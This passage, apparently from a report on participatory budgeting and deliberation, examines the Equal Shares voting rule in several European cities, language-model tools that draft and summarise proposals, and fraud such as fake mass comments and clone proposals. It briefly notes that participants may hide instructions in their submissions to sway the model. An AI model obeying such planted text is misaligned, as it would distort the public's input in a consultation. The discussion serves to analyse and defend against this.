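Some versions fund the project with the lowest payment per supporter first, which favours cheap projects. Kraiczy and colleagues note that this approach provides extended justified representation. The version in the list provides it "up to one project", meaning that if the city funded one more project, at least one member of each group that agrees on projects would have what the group deserves.

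Suppose 100 voters have €10,000 to spend, or €100 each. Sixty of them want a park, and of these, 55 also want a road and 30 also want new benches. The other 40 voters want only a library.

| Project | Cost | Votes | Greedy rule | Equal Shares, €100 each | Equal Shares, €130 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | €6,000 | 60 | funded | funded | funded |
| Road | €4,000 | 55 | funded | – | – |
| Library | €3,000 | 40 | – | funded | funded |
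| Benches | €900 | 30 | – | – | funded |
| Total spent | | | €10,000 | €9,000 | €9,900 |

The greedy rule spends the whole budget on projects the sixty support. If each voter instead controls a €100 share, the sixty spend all their money on the park, and the library's supporters pay €75 each. That leaves €1,000 of the budget unspent, but the people who want benches have no money left to pay for them.

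Cities therefore add one unit of currency to everyone's share, count again, and repeat until the money left can't pay for any further project or the winners would cost more than the budget. In the example, the shares stop rising at €130, when the bench supporters each have €30 left after paying for the park. The shares add up to €13,000, more than the city has, but it never has to spend that much because the library's supporters each have €55 they can't use.

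Kraiczy and colleagues show that this way of raising shares can stop too early. In one real vote, it stopped with less than 15% of the money spent, because the next increase would have added an asphalt project that pushed the total over the budget. With still larger shares, a gravel project would have replaced the asphalt and the city could have spent 60%. The step size also depends on the currency, since one US dollar is worth about 16,000 Indonesian rupiahs. Kraiczy and colleagues instead calculate the smallest increase that changes who pays for what, and they simplify the rule so that everyone who contributes to a project pays the same amount. On data from past votes, this spent about as much of the budget on average and took far less computing.

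### Wieliczka's Green Million

Wieliczka, a Polish municipality near Kraków, was the first to use the rule, in April 2023. It set aside PLN 1 million (about €220,000) for environmental projects and put 64 of them on the ballot. Voters could approve as many as they liked, and 6,586 people voted. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that 30 projects won, at a total cost of PLN 995,079.

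Each voter's equal share was about PLN 151, which was then raised to 313. The first project selected was a set of ten camera traps to catch people dumping litter, which received 720 votes. It cost PLN 5,000, or about 7 per supporter. The next two winners cost about 129 and 172 per supporter, so anyone who had voted for all three had about PLN 5 left.

Project 87, an eco-playground in the village of Śledziejowice, shows how a fairly popular project can lose. It cost PLN 74,000, and its 292 supporters started with about PLN 92,000 between them. But some of them had also voted for the six most popular projects and had paid PLN 18,700 towards those. This left the group with PLN 73,300, which was 700 too little. A project with only 101 votes won because it cost PLN 8,300, or about 82 per supporter.

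Project 21, a nature trail, lost even though it had the seventh-highest number of votes. It cost PLN 100,000, but its 496 supporters had only 93,900 left after paying for winning projects. Among them, 43% had also voted for project 6, the restoration of a green area, and had together paid about 40,000 towards it. A supporter of the trail who expected project 6 to win anyway could have saved money for the trail by not voting for project 6. The University of Warsaw therefore goes too far in describing the rule as resistant to manipulation.

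Project 16, a "green lesson", was the losing project that came closest to being funded. It cost PLN 50,000, and its 376 supporters had PLN 49,998 left between them. According to the technical report on the count, *Wieliczka Zielony Milion 2023* (2023), one more złoty per voter would have taken the cost of the winners over PLN 1 million. The shares probably stopped rising because that extra złoty would also have given project 16's supporters enough to pay for it, when the city had less than PLN 5,000 left.

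Outsiders can check the count using the technical report, which contains a discrepancy. It gives each voter's share as PLN 312.84, but its round-by-round tables start from PLN 315.84, so the 720 supporters of the camera traps hold PLN 227,402 in the first round instead of PLN 225,242. Project 87 falls short with either figure. But another project loses by PLN 2, so the organizers should explain the difference of PLN 3 per voter.

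### Would the greedy rule have done worse?

Flis and colleagues also applied the greedy rule to the same ballots. The table combines their results with figures calculated from the published costs and vote totals.

| | Greedy rule | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 23 | 30 |
| Voters with no funded choice | 28% | 18% |
| The same, among people who voted for two or more projects | 15% | 9% |
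| Funded choices per voter | 1.47 | 1.61 |
| Cost of the funded projects that the average voter had chosen | PLN 70,000 | PLN 64,000 |
| Longest distance from a resident to a funded project | 6.1 km | 3.4 km |

The greedy rule would have funded four projects, including 87, 21 and 16, for about PLN 256,000. Equal Shares funded eleven cheaper projects with almost the same sum. Those eleven received 2,414 votes in total, compared with 1,453 for the four.

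The team that made this comparison includes the rule's designers, who have a reason to choose measures on which it does well. Anyone can recompute the greedy winners and the averages of 1.47 and 1.61 from the published totals, and they are correct. Checking the figures of 18% and 28% requires the individual ballots. Counting funded projects favours a rule that funds many small ones, since a PLN 600 set of nesting boxes counts as much as a PLN 100,000 park. Measured by money, the greedy rule is about 10% ahead, as the fifth row shows. The drop in the number of people who get nothing is the better argument for Equal Shares because it doesn't depend on how one values a large project against a small one.

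Wieliczka's residents cast these ballots under the new rule, and they might have voted differently or proposed different projects if they had expected a greedy count. Half of the voters (3,328) chose only one project, so they had no second choice for either rule to count.

### Aarau and its popular loser

Aarau, a Swiss city of about 22,000 people, used the rule in June 2023 and studied what voters thought of it. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, who helped design the process, describe it in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025). Residents submitted 161 ideas, which organizers merged and screened down to 33 projects, and 1,703 people voted. *Upgrading Democracies* gives the budget as 55,000 Swiss francs, while Pournaras's *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) gives it as 50,000.

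Voters distributed ten points over at least three projects instead of casting approval votes. Yang and Scheurer (2025), in *Komitee Equal Shares*, give the general formula for ballots of this kind. A project with cost c is affordable at price q if

c = Σ min(q × pᵢ, bᵢ)

where pᵢ is the number of points voter i gave it, bᵢ is the money that voter has left, and the sum runs over all voters. The rule funds the project with the lowest q, takes the payments, and repeats. Someone who gave a project four points therefore pays four times as much as someone who gave it one, until the money runs out.

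Seventeen projects won, whereas the greedy rule would have funded seven based on the same points. Five districts got more projects than under the greedy rule, and none got fewer. The main loser was "Wild bees' paradise", the third most popular project, which 34% of voters supported. It would have cost 40% of the budget, but its supporters had only 34% of the money, even if they spent it on nothing else. A popular project in the Polish town of Świecie lost for the same reason later that year. It had the support of 24% of voters but would have cost 37% of the budget.

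By the end of 2024, the winning teams had completed nine of the seventeen projects, and five had received extensions. The other three could not go ahead, mostly because of feasibility and cost.

Pournaras and colleagues also compare Aarau with Zurich, which ran a similar scheme under the greedy rule in 2021. Zurich has about 19 times as many residents but drew only 1,804 voters. This is weak evidence about the voting rule's effect, because turnout also depends on publicity, and Aarau's council sent a survey invitation to all its citizens.

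### What Aarau's voters thought of the rule

From January to March 2023, before the vote, 3,592 people answered a survey that included a simple made-up budget vote. It asked which of the two rules' outcomes they preferred and which they thought was fairer. After the vote, 808 people answered a second survey about the real results. They saw the winners under each rule and judged the two outcomes, then read an explanation of the rules and judged the outcomes again. Anonymous codes linked the answers, and 252 people took part in both surveys and the vote.

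As its control, the study makes comparisons within the same group of people: between the two rules, between before and after the vote, and between outcomes with and without an explanation. No group took part in a real vote under the greedy rule.

| | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred Equal Shares | 54% | 80% |
| Found Equal Shares fairer | 45% | 89% |

Most of the change came from seeing the outcomes, and explaining the calculation added only about 5%. People who had voted for the bee project tended to prefer Equal Shares and find it fairer. Support was also higher among voters who got little of what they wanted than among those who got a lot. This last finding is the study's best evidence for legitimacy, since the voters who gained most had an obvious reason to like the rule.

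Other survey answers were less favourable. Only 53% said they understood how the rule calculates the winners. 56% understood why it is hard for popular projects to win, and 41% found that fair. Many people evidently thought Equal Shares was fairer than the greedy rule but still disliked how it treated projects like the bees.

There are reasons to be careful with the headline figures. The 252 respondents were interested enough to vote and answer two long surveys. They also compared a made-up example before the vote with a real result after it, so the switch in examples may account for part of the change. The p-values that Pournaras and colleagues report, 0.0034 for preference and 0.028 for fairness, are much larger than expected for changes of 26 and 44 percentage points among 252 people, so some of the results may come from smaller subgroups.

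Pournaras and colleagues trained a model to predict from survey answers how each person's view changed, and it was right 86% of the time. People who moved towards Equal Shares tended to be more altruistic and more willing to compromise. Those who moved away tended to be dissatisfied and mistrustful and to have supported the bee project. The researchers call these explanations causal, but accurate predictions don't show that altruism makes people favour a rule.

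### Splitting the money between a rule and a discussion

In Winterthur, also in Switzerland, a cultural foundation lets a committee of residents distribute roughly 400,000 francs a year to arts projects. For the 2024 round, it invited 300 randomly chosen residents, and 37 accepted. They cut 134 applications to 56 and cast approval votes online, and 35 of them then met for a day to decide.

*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* describes how the committee divided the decision between the voting rule and discussion. A slider on a screen set how much of the money Equal Shares would allocate, and the list of winning projects changed as the slider moved. The committee settled on half, or 190,000 francs, which paid for 18 projects. Small groups could veto any of these projects or change its budget. They vetoed none, but the committee cut the budget for an online events calendar from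 18,000 to 9,000 francs.

Residents allocated the other half of the budget through discussion. They talked first in groups of people who had voted alike and then in mixed groups, and each group ranked five projects. The organizers added up the points from these rankings and funded 17 more projects, only seven of which would have won on the online votes alone. The mixed groups' rankings followed the online votes closely. The like-minded groups more often backed projects with few online votes, which suggests that people with unusual tastes benefited more from talking among themselves than from talking with everyone.

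Afterwards, 62% of survey respondents rated Equal Shares "very fair" and 23% "somewhat fair". Most respondents (81%) wanted to keep the even split between voting and discussion, but the organizers had set the slider to half in advance, and people often stick with a default. Cutting a project's budget after the count can undo some of the proportionality, because its supporters have already paid for the project at its full price.

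In 2025, a committee of 38 residents used the rule to allocate all the money, awarding 378,901 francs to 43 of 121 proposals. They first agreed on eight goals for the funding, such as inclusion and creativity. Groups then judged how well the proposals served each goal, and members voted individually by distributing points. The software gave virtual money to both the members and the goals, so a project could win with payments from either. A "voting receipt" for each winning project showed how much of its virtual money came from individual votes and how much from the groups' judgments.

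Yang and Scheurer designed this version, and Scheurer works for the foundation that runs the committee. Their receipts address a weakness seen in Aarau, where nearly half of the people surveyed did not say they understood the calculation. But it is much easier to explain the calculation to 38 people who have met several times than to thousands of residents who vote once on a website.

### Which cities have adopted the rule

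After Wieliczka, the rule spread to Świecie in Poland, Aarau and Winterthur in Switzerland, and Assen in the Netherlands. Pruszków county, near Warsaw, also tried it. According to the University of Warsaw, the county's good experience led the city of Pruszków's council to adopt the rule by April 2025 for its entire citizens' budget, about PLN 2.2 million. Piotr Skowron, one of the rule's designers, expected it to be the largest budget decided by Equal Shares.

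In 2024, Kraków's residents funded 163 projects worth PLN 46 million, about 21 times Pruszków's budget. None of Poland's largest cities had adopted the rule by April 2025, and Kraiczy and colleagues also found it only in smaller communities. The published accounts come mostly from the rule's designers and from places that adopted it, so it is hard to tell how many councils considered it and declined, or tried it and went back to their old method. The growing list of adopters is therefore weak evidence that cities are satisfied with the rule.

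The data for judging other cities have grown much faster. Pabulib, an open library of participatory budgeting votes, held 1,987 data files from 30 cities in 2026, covering 37,522 projects and about 8.5 million vote records. For many approval votes, its website now shows which projects would have won under Equal Shares and which actually won, so a council can see what the rule would have done in its own city before deciding whether to adopt it. The comparison has the same weakness as the one in Wieliczka, because residents cast those ballots expecting a different count. The choice of rule makes no difference when the money covers every project, as it did in the votes behind 35 of the 201 files in the latest update.

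### What carries over to a law

The rule can also choose a shortlist of proposals for lawmakers with little change. The budget is then the number of places on the list, and each proposal takes up one. With ten places and 1,000 participants, each person controls a hundredth of a place, so it takes 100 people to fill one.

In the earlier example, 510 participants approve one set of ten proposals and 490 approve another. The larger group can buy five places and the smaller group four, with one place left over. Raising the shares by about 2% lets the smaller group buy a fifth. The result is the same five-five split that proportional approval voting produces, and the convener can explain it as a purchase instead of a sum of fractions.

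Missing votes are a bigger obstacle. Every voter had the full list of 64 projects in Wieliczka and 33 in Aarau, so leaving a project unmarked could reasonably count as not supporting it. In a consultation with 628 proposals, a blank usually means that the participant never saw the proposal. Equal Shares would treat that participant as unwilling to pay for it, and proposals that few people saw would lose for that reason alone. A convener could avoid this by first cutting the list to a few dozen proposals and then asking everyone to vote on all of them, as Aarau did with its 161 ideas.

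Proportional voting is harder to use for writing laws than for spending a budget, because the compromise in Aarau depended on being able to divide the money. The bee project's supporters lost, but the money it would have taken paid for several smaller projects. In the Finnish law on off-road traffic, participants had to choose between letting landowners refuse a new route and allowing routes without their consent, and the right to refuse can't be divided in proportion to the votes. Clauses of a law also depend on one another, whereas a library or playground usually works just as well whether or not the city also builds a park.

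Pournaras includes amendments to legislation among the decisions that could benefit from alternatives to majority voting. The benefit is most plausible where lawmaking resembles a budget, as in allocating committee time, filling places on an agenda, or choosing among amendments that don't affect one another. The evidence from Wieliczka, Aarau and Winterthur covers only public spending, so a parliament that tried a proportional rule on amendments would be the first to test it for that purpose.

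## Using language models to draft and summarize proposals

A proportional rule can fill a shortlist only with proposals that somebody has written, and it requires information about who supports each one. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write and answer questions in ordinary language, can help with both. They can write new proposals, such as a compromise between two that participants submitted. They can also predict how a participant would vote on an unseen proposal, based on what that person has written.

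*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses the 2016 Brexit referendum to show why new options matter. British voters could choose only between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union, even if more of them would have backed something in between. Predicting missing votes is less new, since Polis already fills them in with the average vote. But Polis needs some people to vote on a proposal before it can compute an average, whereas a language model can predict votes on a proposal that was just written.

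### Writing a shortlist from free text

Fish and colleagues first prove that a procedure is fair if a language model answers two kinds of question perfectly, and then measure how close a real model comes. In the first kind, the model predicts how highly a given participant would rate a given proposal. In the second, the model is given a group and a number, say 20, and must find the proposal whose 20th-highest rating within the group is as high as possible.

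With 100 participants and five places on the shortlist, the procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model for the proposal that best suits some 20 of the participants.
2. Put it on the shortlist, predict everyone's rating of it, and assign it to the 20 people with the highest ratings.
3. Set those people aside and repeat with the rest until the list is full.

The result meets a version of justified representation in which every listed proposal represents the same number of people. If 80 participants hold one view and 20 the opposite, the first view gets four of the five places. More exactly, if 20 or more people would all rate the same proposal at least 5 out of 6, at least one of them must be assigned a proposal that they rate 5 or higher, and the same holds for every other rating.

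The proof starts with the first member of such a group to be assigned a proposal. The whole group was still waiting then, so the model could have returned the proposal they all rate 5. It must therefore have returned one that 20 people rate at least 5, and this member was among those 20.

The guarantee covers every proposal that anyone could write, not just those on a list, but it assumes that every prediction is right and that the model always finds the best possible text. Researchers can test the predictions against real ratings, but they can't check whether the text is the best possible, because nobody knows what the best text would be.

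The model also has to read everyone's opinions at once. If it can read only an eighth of them at a time, then with 10,000 participants and a shortlist of five, any procedure that guarantees the result in every case would have to ask it for at least about 10⁷² proposals. Fish and colleagues regard the cases that require so many requests as contrived. If opinions follow a reasonably simple pattern, a random sample of participants is enough, and its size depends on the length of the shortlist but not on the number of participants.

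### The abortion pilot and its sequel

In August 2024 the team tried the procedure with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recruited a group of 100 US residents that matched the public by gender and 2020 vote. The participants answered open-ended questions about abortion and rated five example proposals. The procedure turned their answers into three proposals for legal abortion, one against, and one that expressed discomfort but supported legality in cases of special hardship.

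A second sample of 100 people then rated how well each proposal captured their own view. The team matched 20 people to each proposal to maximize the average rating. For comparison, they did the same with five proposals GPT-4o wrote in response to a single request.

| Rating of the matched proposal | Full procedure | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" | 30 people | 28 people |
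| Less than "well" | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average, from 0 to 6 | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The full procedure satisfied 84 people out of 100, while a single request to the model satisfied 78. Most of the success therefore came from having a capable model and five proposals to choose from, not from the voting procedure. The team also checked each list against the proposals on the other, and neither list broke the representation rule. Breaking it would have taken a group of 20 dissatisfied people, but the largest group had five people for the full procedure and nine for the single request.

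The team tested the predicted votes separately by hiding one of each participant's example ratings and asking the model to predict it. The average error was 0.93 points on the scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. But the model had a lot of information about the participants, who spent a median of 26 minutes writing. A typical first visit to Polis lasts under four minutes.

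The original proof holds only if the model's answers are perfect. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel to the first paper, show how the guarantee weakens as errors grow. If predictions are never off by more than β points and the text the model writes falls short by at most δ points, a group can end up to 2β + δ points worse off than it should be. With β = δ = 1 on a six-point scale, a group whose members could all have had a proposal they rate 6 is guaranteed only that one member gets a proposal they rate at least 3. No method can guarantee a smaller loss with errors of this size. Because β limits the largest error, a convener can't work out the guarantee from the average error of 0.93.

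The sequel also replaces the fixed number of places with a word limit, so a group with a tenth of the participants controls a tenth of the words. Boehmer and colleagues tested this method on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green. The method beat four alternatives every time. On the Bowling Green comments it scored 3.54 out of 6, against 2.54 to 3.06 for the others. However, GPT-4o supplied the scores as well as the proposals. To keep the test independent, the team gave it different instructions for scoring. Its predictions under the two sets of instructions agreed only weakly, so at least one set of predictions must be a poor guide to what the 41 people thought.

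### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which shares its name with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes one statement for a whole group to endorse. Its designers published it in the journal *Science* in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works. Up to five participants spend about 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each begins by writing a short opinion, and four steps follow:

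1. One model drafts 16 group statements. A second model, which learned from earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner.
2. The machine does this four times, and the participants rank the four winners. The same rule picks one from their real rankings.
3. Participants criticize the chosen statement in writing, the machine drafts revisions, and they vote again.
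4. They choose between the original statement and the revised one.

The group thus sees four of 64 drafts in the first round, and predicted votes eliminate the other 60. The voting rule is the Schulze method, which handles majority cycles by counting indirect wins. The strength of a chain of head-to-head wins is the number of votes in its narrowest win. In the earlier example with three proposals, A beats B with 52 votes, but B beats C with 64 and C beats A with 55. The chain from B through C to A has a strength of 55, which exceeds A's 52 votes against B, so B ranks above A. B also ranks above C and wins.

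The experiments had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of people acting as mediators. That lead is modest, and the AI's larger advantage is speed, since it needs seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes. Groups were also less divided after the process, and the results held up in a demographically representative British sample.

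The designers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements. The model that predicted the rankings was small and already dated, but it did better than a large general-purpose model because it had learned from people's real rankings.

Chooi and colleagues object to using the Schulze method because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral drafts that people see as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting draft, it wins. Under the rule Chooi and colleagues propose, the minority could block it. In their tests on preferences simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a sizeable group had good grounds to reject.

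The experiments also provide little evidence about large groups. Tessler and colleagues worry that a statement for thousands of people could become bland, and that nobody could check whether it reflected real opinions. They suggest, but have not tested, dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and finding a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But if each level simply followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 residents could decide the outcome (six at each of six tables in each of six clusters).

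### The Bowling Green consultation

The consultation in Bowling Green involved far more people but gave a language model a smaller role. Its 7,890 participants responded 1,034,868 times, or about 263 times per proposal, according to Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI*.

Google's Jigsaw unit approached the county, PBS reports. Doug Gorman, the elected head of the county government, had already gathered about 100 community leaders to plan for growth when Jigsaw offered its new tool, Sensemaker. Besides sorting the proposals and measuring agreement, it highlighted the most prominent ones and wrote the public report. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* reports that this took minutes, while a team working by hand would have needed days or weeks.

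Sensemaker was used after the voting, so it wrote nothing that residents voted on, and its agreement figures came from their votes. Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News, in *What Could BG Be?*, that redeveloping the riverfront had over 80% positive feedback. Anyone can check such a figure against the published votes, but it is harder to check whether the tool highlighted the right proposals.

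The volunteer groups' work led to nine initiatives. The consultation has also fed into the area's comprehensive plan, though planners first had to sort the votes into the plan's categories. A national follow-up, "We the People", began in September 2025 with a total of about 2,500 people from every congressional district, according to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*. Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute ran it, rather than a government, and it had a third as many participants as Bowling Green's consultation.

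### Predicted votes and consent

People have not agreed to the votes that a model predicts for them. The Habermas Machine uses predicted votes to decide what people vote on but lets them make the final choice. In Fish and colleagues' procedure, predicted votes determine the whole shortlist. For important decisions, they therefore want participants to vote on the finished list alongside proposals that other participants wrote. The convener would adopt the list only if no group large enough to deserve a place on it preferred one of those proposals. This is a sound safeguard, but it requires many of the real votes that the predictions were meant to replace.

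Tessler and colleagues would let participants see the predictions about them and correct mistakes. That may be necessary when people write only a little. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion and judged a summary of other people's opinions. General-purpose models given the same opinion and summary predicted these judgments poorly, with correlations of at most 0.4 (1 would be a perfect match). A small model trained on such judgments reached about 0.48.

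Some researchers would have language models do the discussing as well. *Habermolt* (2026) lets AI representatives deliberate for people, who would otherwise still have to read, write and come back however fast the mediator is. The evidence so far is against treating the outcome as the public's. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups reached agreement more often than the human groups they imitated. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used real respondents' survey answers to simulate a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. It concludes that a simulation can look like a deliberation even if the simulated participants don't match the population or change their minds for the same reasons. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic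 Deliberation at Scale*, would keep language models at a distance from formal decisions and use them to help citizens find information and express themselves.

### Minority views and the choice of model

Summaries can also leave people out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compared 18 models' summaries of 3,000 opinions on ten questions and found that they consistently gave minority views too little space. The order in which a model received the opinions also mattered. The scores came from the small trained model rather than people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

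The Habermas Machine did better at representing minority opinions. Its first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight. Chooi and colleagues argue that this held only on average, which doesn't protect the minority in a particular group. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tries to protect minorities earlier, as the statement is generated, by treating each successive piece of text as a group decision that has to be fair to everyone.

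The convener chooses the model, its instructions and the voting rule, and each choice can change the result. Chooi and colleagues found that statements from a model poorly matched to the population were noticeably easier for groups to reject. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarizes Palomo Hernández's argument that such choices reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Grossi points out that any overview of a large consultation has to estimate opinions that people never gave, so avoiding language models wouldn't remove the problem.

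Tessler and colleagues argue that the voting rule is open to inspection, and that a convener could change it to give minorities more weight. The text the models write can't be inspected in the same way, but a convener can make it easier to check by publishing the opinions, instructions, model version and rejected drafts, so that others can repeat the process with a different model. Participants may also try to influence the model by hiding instructions in what they submit. Boehmer and colleagues list this risk alongside bias and opacity, and say that their method should at most inform political decisions, not automate them.

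## Checking the count and withstanding manipulation

After a consultation, a convener should be able to show that each vote came from one eligible person, that officials applied the rule they had published, and that an outsider who applies it to the published data gets the same result. Publishing the votes lets anyone repeat the count, but it doesn't show that real people cast them, and a recount can't correct for fake votes.

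### Fake participants

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on repealing net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

Both sides had fake support. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments for repeal, or about 50 cents per comment. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments against repeal, and investigators did not identify the source of another 1.6 million opposing it.

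The industry group hired marketing firms that copied names and addresses they already held and claimed these people had joined the campaign. One firm copied information leaked in a data breach. Since the names belonged to real people, checking that each name and address existed would not have exposed the fraud. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. Three of the marketing firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, and Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three more later agreed to pay $615,000.

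Fake comments to the FCC outnumbered real ones by about four to one, but the FCC was not holding a vote. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that US rulemaking law doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments and puts more weight on their substance. A consultation that ranks proposals by votes lacks this protection.

### What language models have changed

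One student was able to submit millions of comments in 2017, and language models now make it easy to word each one differently. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, handles mass mailings by publishing one sample of near-identical letters with the total number received. Tech Policy Press looked for form letters among some 51,000 comments on a federal grants rule and found that they made up about 16%. Neither method would detect a campaign in which no two letters resemble each other.

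A case in Southern California shows how hard it is to assess such a campaign. Canary Media reports that the region's air quality board voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules to phase out gas appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. A consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI, to deliver the messages. According to Government Technology, CiviClick's chief executive attributed the comments to outreach to more than half a million people.

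The agency's security team asked a few of the supposed senders to confirm their messages, and at least three knew nothing about them, according to CleanTechnica (2026). These denials show that some messages were false, but not how many. Environmental and health groups have asked prosecutors to investigate. Planning Magazine says the emails swayed the decision, which is hard to establish for a 7–5 vote. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a group faces similar accusations over its campaign against a rule on gas water heaters. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the group claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay.

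A convener can learn more from the same check by contacting a random sample. If 59 randomly chosen participants all confirm their votes, the convener can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the votes are fake. To lower that limit to 1%, the convener needs 299 confirmations, however many people voted.

Many participants won't reply when the convener asks them to confirm that they voted. If the convener contacts 300 participants and 120 confirm, 6 say they didn't vote and 174 don't answer, the share of fake votes could be anywhere from 2% to 60%, before allowing for sampling error. Asking participants at the time of voting whether they will answer a later check should raise the response rate. The convener should also publish the number who didn't reply.

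### Totals that anyone could inflate

A comment total can be wrong even when the comments are genuine. Regulations.gov, the US government's comment website, used to ask people who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented, and added their answer to the published count. Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, tested this in July 2026 by entering 999,999 on a land-management notice that had 310 comments. By the next day, the notice's total was over a million.

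News outlets had reported about 500,000 comments on the federal grants rule. Regulations.gov showed 496,606 received but only 164,654 posted, according to Marcum and Haddad (2026) in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. They also compared the two counts for 300 randomly chosen proposed rules. Most matched closely, but a maintenance order for one aircraft model had 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. They can't prove that somebody inflated the received count, but they have no other explanation.

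The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026 but left the old totals in place. Marcum and Haddad worked out the date from archived copies of the site's code.

A gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can have an innocent explanation. A rule on water pollution showed 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted, probably because EPA had posted 47 sample letters to represent mass mailings. Conveners should therefore publish the number of submissions received, the number counted, and the reason for any difference.

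### Identity checks, privacy and turnout

The damage that fake accounts can do depends on the voting rule. In the earlier shortlist example, 510 participants approve set A and 490 approve set B. Under approval voting, 21 fake supporters of set B would give it all ten places. Under proportional approval voting, each set would keep its five places. But a proportional rule makes it easier to get a single fringe proposal onto the list. It would take 99 fake accounts that approve only that proposal, compared with 511 under approval voting.

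Identity checks can also change the result by keeping real people away. If 51 of the 510 and 24 of the 490 find a check too intrusive and leave, set B leads by 466 to 459 and takes all ten places under approval voting. This difference of about five percentage points in dropout rates has the same effect as the 21 fake accounts. People without official documents, or with reasons to distrust the government, are the most likely to leave.

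Regulations.gov has relied on light checks. It uses reCAPTCHA, a test for telling people from software, which GSA describes as admitting only "real people". The test can't show whether a person is eligible or has already commented under another name. GSA's terms also allowed organizations to submit their members' comments in bulk if they certified that, to the best of their knowledge, the comments came from real persons.

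GSA switched off this bulk channel in August 2025 (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool*, 2025), but people could still comment on the site itself. Skerry objects in *No Comment* that the closure took away a tool advocacy groups used to help the public take part and gave corporate lobbyists an advantage.

A reader who commented on Haddad and Marcum's post suggests letting only official organizations submit in bulk, for example by requiring a tax number. The reader had audited attachments claiming to represent more than 99 comments between 2005 and 2020, and found inflated numbers only from groups that were not legitimate organizations. Submitting in bulk would be easier for members than writing separately, but this rule would leave out informal groups of residents.

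In DirectDemocracyP2P, open-source petition software, participants sign certificates stating that other people exist and are eligible. The software uses these certificates to estimate how much of the claimed membership is real. This avoids a central register, so no ministry has to hold everyone's identity documents, but the certificates reveal who vouches for whom, and fake accounts can vouch for one another.

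A government with a population register has a simpler way to keep residents' names separate from their ballots. One office sends each eligible resident a single-use code, and another office receives ballots that carry codes but no names. Residents have to trust the two offices not to combine their lists. The effort makes sense for a binding vote on a budget, but less so for an open call for ideas, where the value of a suggestion doesn't depend on who sends it.

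### Copies of a proposal

A person with one verified account can still change the result by adding a proposal. Suppose 60 participants prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Somebody then submits a slightly worse copy of B, and everyone ranks it just below B. The table shows the Borda points each participant gives.

| Ranking | Participants | A | B | Copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B > copy | 60 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
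| B > copy > A | 40 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total points | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B now wins by 140 to 120, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Every participant gives B a point for beating its copy, but only 60 give A a point for beating the copy. With enough copies, even a very unpopular proposal can win. If 90 participants prefer A and 10 prefer B, adding nine copies of B, each slightly worse than the last, puts B ahead by 910 to 900.

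The attack works only if the copies are visibly worse. If participants are equally likely to prefer either version, B and its copy average 90 points each, and A wins with 120. An attacker would therefore submit something like the same playground at a higher price. Software that searches for identical text would miss it, and a moderator might accept it as a separate proposal. Ordinary participants also submit many duplicates innocently, as they did in Bowling Green.

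Other rules are less affected by the copy in this example. A still beats both versions of B by 60 to 40, so it remains the Condorcet winner. Instant runoff drops the copy first because it is nobody's favourite, and A then wins. Under approval voting, a copy adds nothing to B's total, but both versions may take places on the shortlist. A proportional rule limits this because B's supporters use up part of their share on each version.

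Baumeister and colleagues point out that the standard way of training language models on human ratings amounts to a Borda count, so copies can distort it too.

### Insincere votes

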